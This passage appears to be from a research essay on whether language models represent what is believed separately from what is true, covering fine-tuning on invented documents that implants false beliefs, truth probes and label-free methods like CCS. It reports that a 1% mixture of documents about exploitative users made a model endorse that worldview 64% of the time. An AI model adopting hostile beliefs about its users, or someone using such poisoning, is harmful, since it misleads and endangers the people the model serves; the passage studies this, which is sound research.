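A small amount of text may be enough to change a model's stated beliefs on such a subject. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the fine-tuning text, or roughly 360 documents' worth, the model endorsed the claims of the world they described 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. Kumar and colleagues don't report probe scores for these mixtures.

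Well-established facts are harder to overwrite. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used similar invented documents to teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model 24 falsehoods, typically one at a time. After training, many of the plausible ones, such as a false report about a golfer's career, looked like genuine knowledge in the model's activations. Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, could still be distinguished from genuine knowledge. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

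This may differ from role-play because of how the text presents the claim. A few hundred answers in Darwin's voice give the model a reason to treat the aether as Darwin's belief, but when thousands of documents by apparently unrelated authors all state the same claim as fact, the model has no particular person to attribute it to. If this explanation is right, a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true when the text shows who holds the belief.

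### What separation would buy

A method that could find this separation would be most useful for errors that people have already corrected in writing. The table shows the likely result for three kinds of training text, assuming a researcher has found a general truth direction.

| What the training text contains | Example | What the truth direction would favour |
|---|---|---|
| A belief and its correction | Light travels through the aether | The correction |
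| A belief that nobody corrects | Human cells have 48 chromosomes, in text from before 1931 | The belief |
| Rival claims, each stated as fact by one side | Contested political claims | Possibly whichever side the model is imitating |

In the first case, separation could help a great deal. People may repeat a myth far more often than they correct it, but a method that followed the corrections would still get the right answer. This would require the model to learn from the corrections. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims marked as false in their training documents.

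In the second case, representing what is believed separately from what is true does not help. A model can only represent a claim as widely believed but false if something in its training indicated that the claim is false. Otherwise, the model treats the shared mistake as fact. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) makes a similar point about truth probes, suggesting that they may detect the model's own belief, which can differ from what is correct.

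A label-free method would also have to choose between the two directions. The labelled probe for what an era believed was 95.2% accurate, and CCS's loss would be just as low for that era's answers as for the true ones. A researcher could settle the choice by labelling a few superseded beliefs, such as the aether, for which the two directions give different answers. Those labels would rule out the Victorian consensus but not today's, because the people who wrote them would share it.
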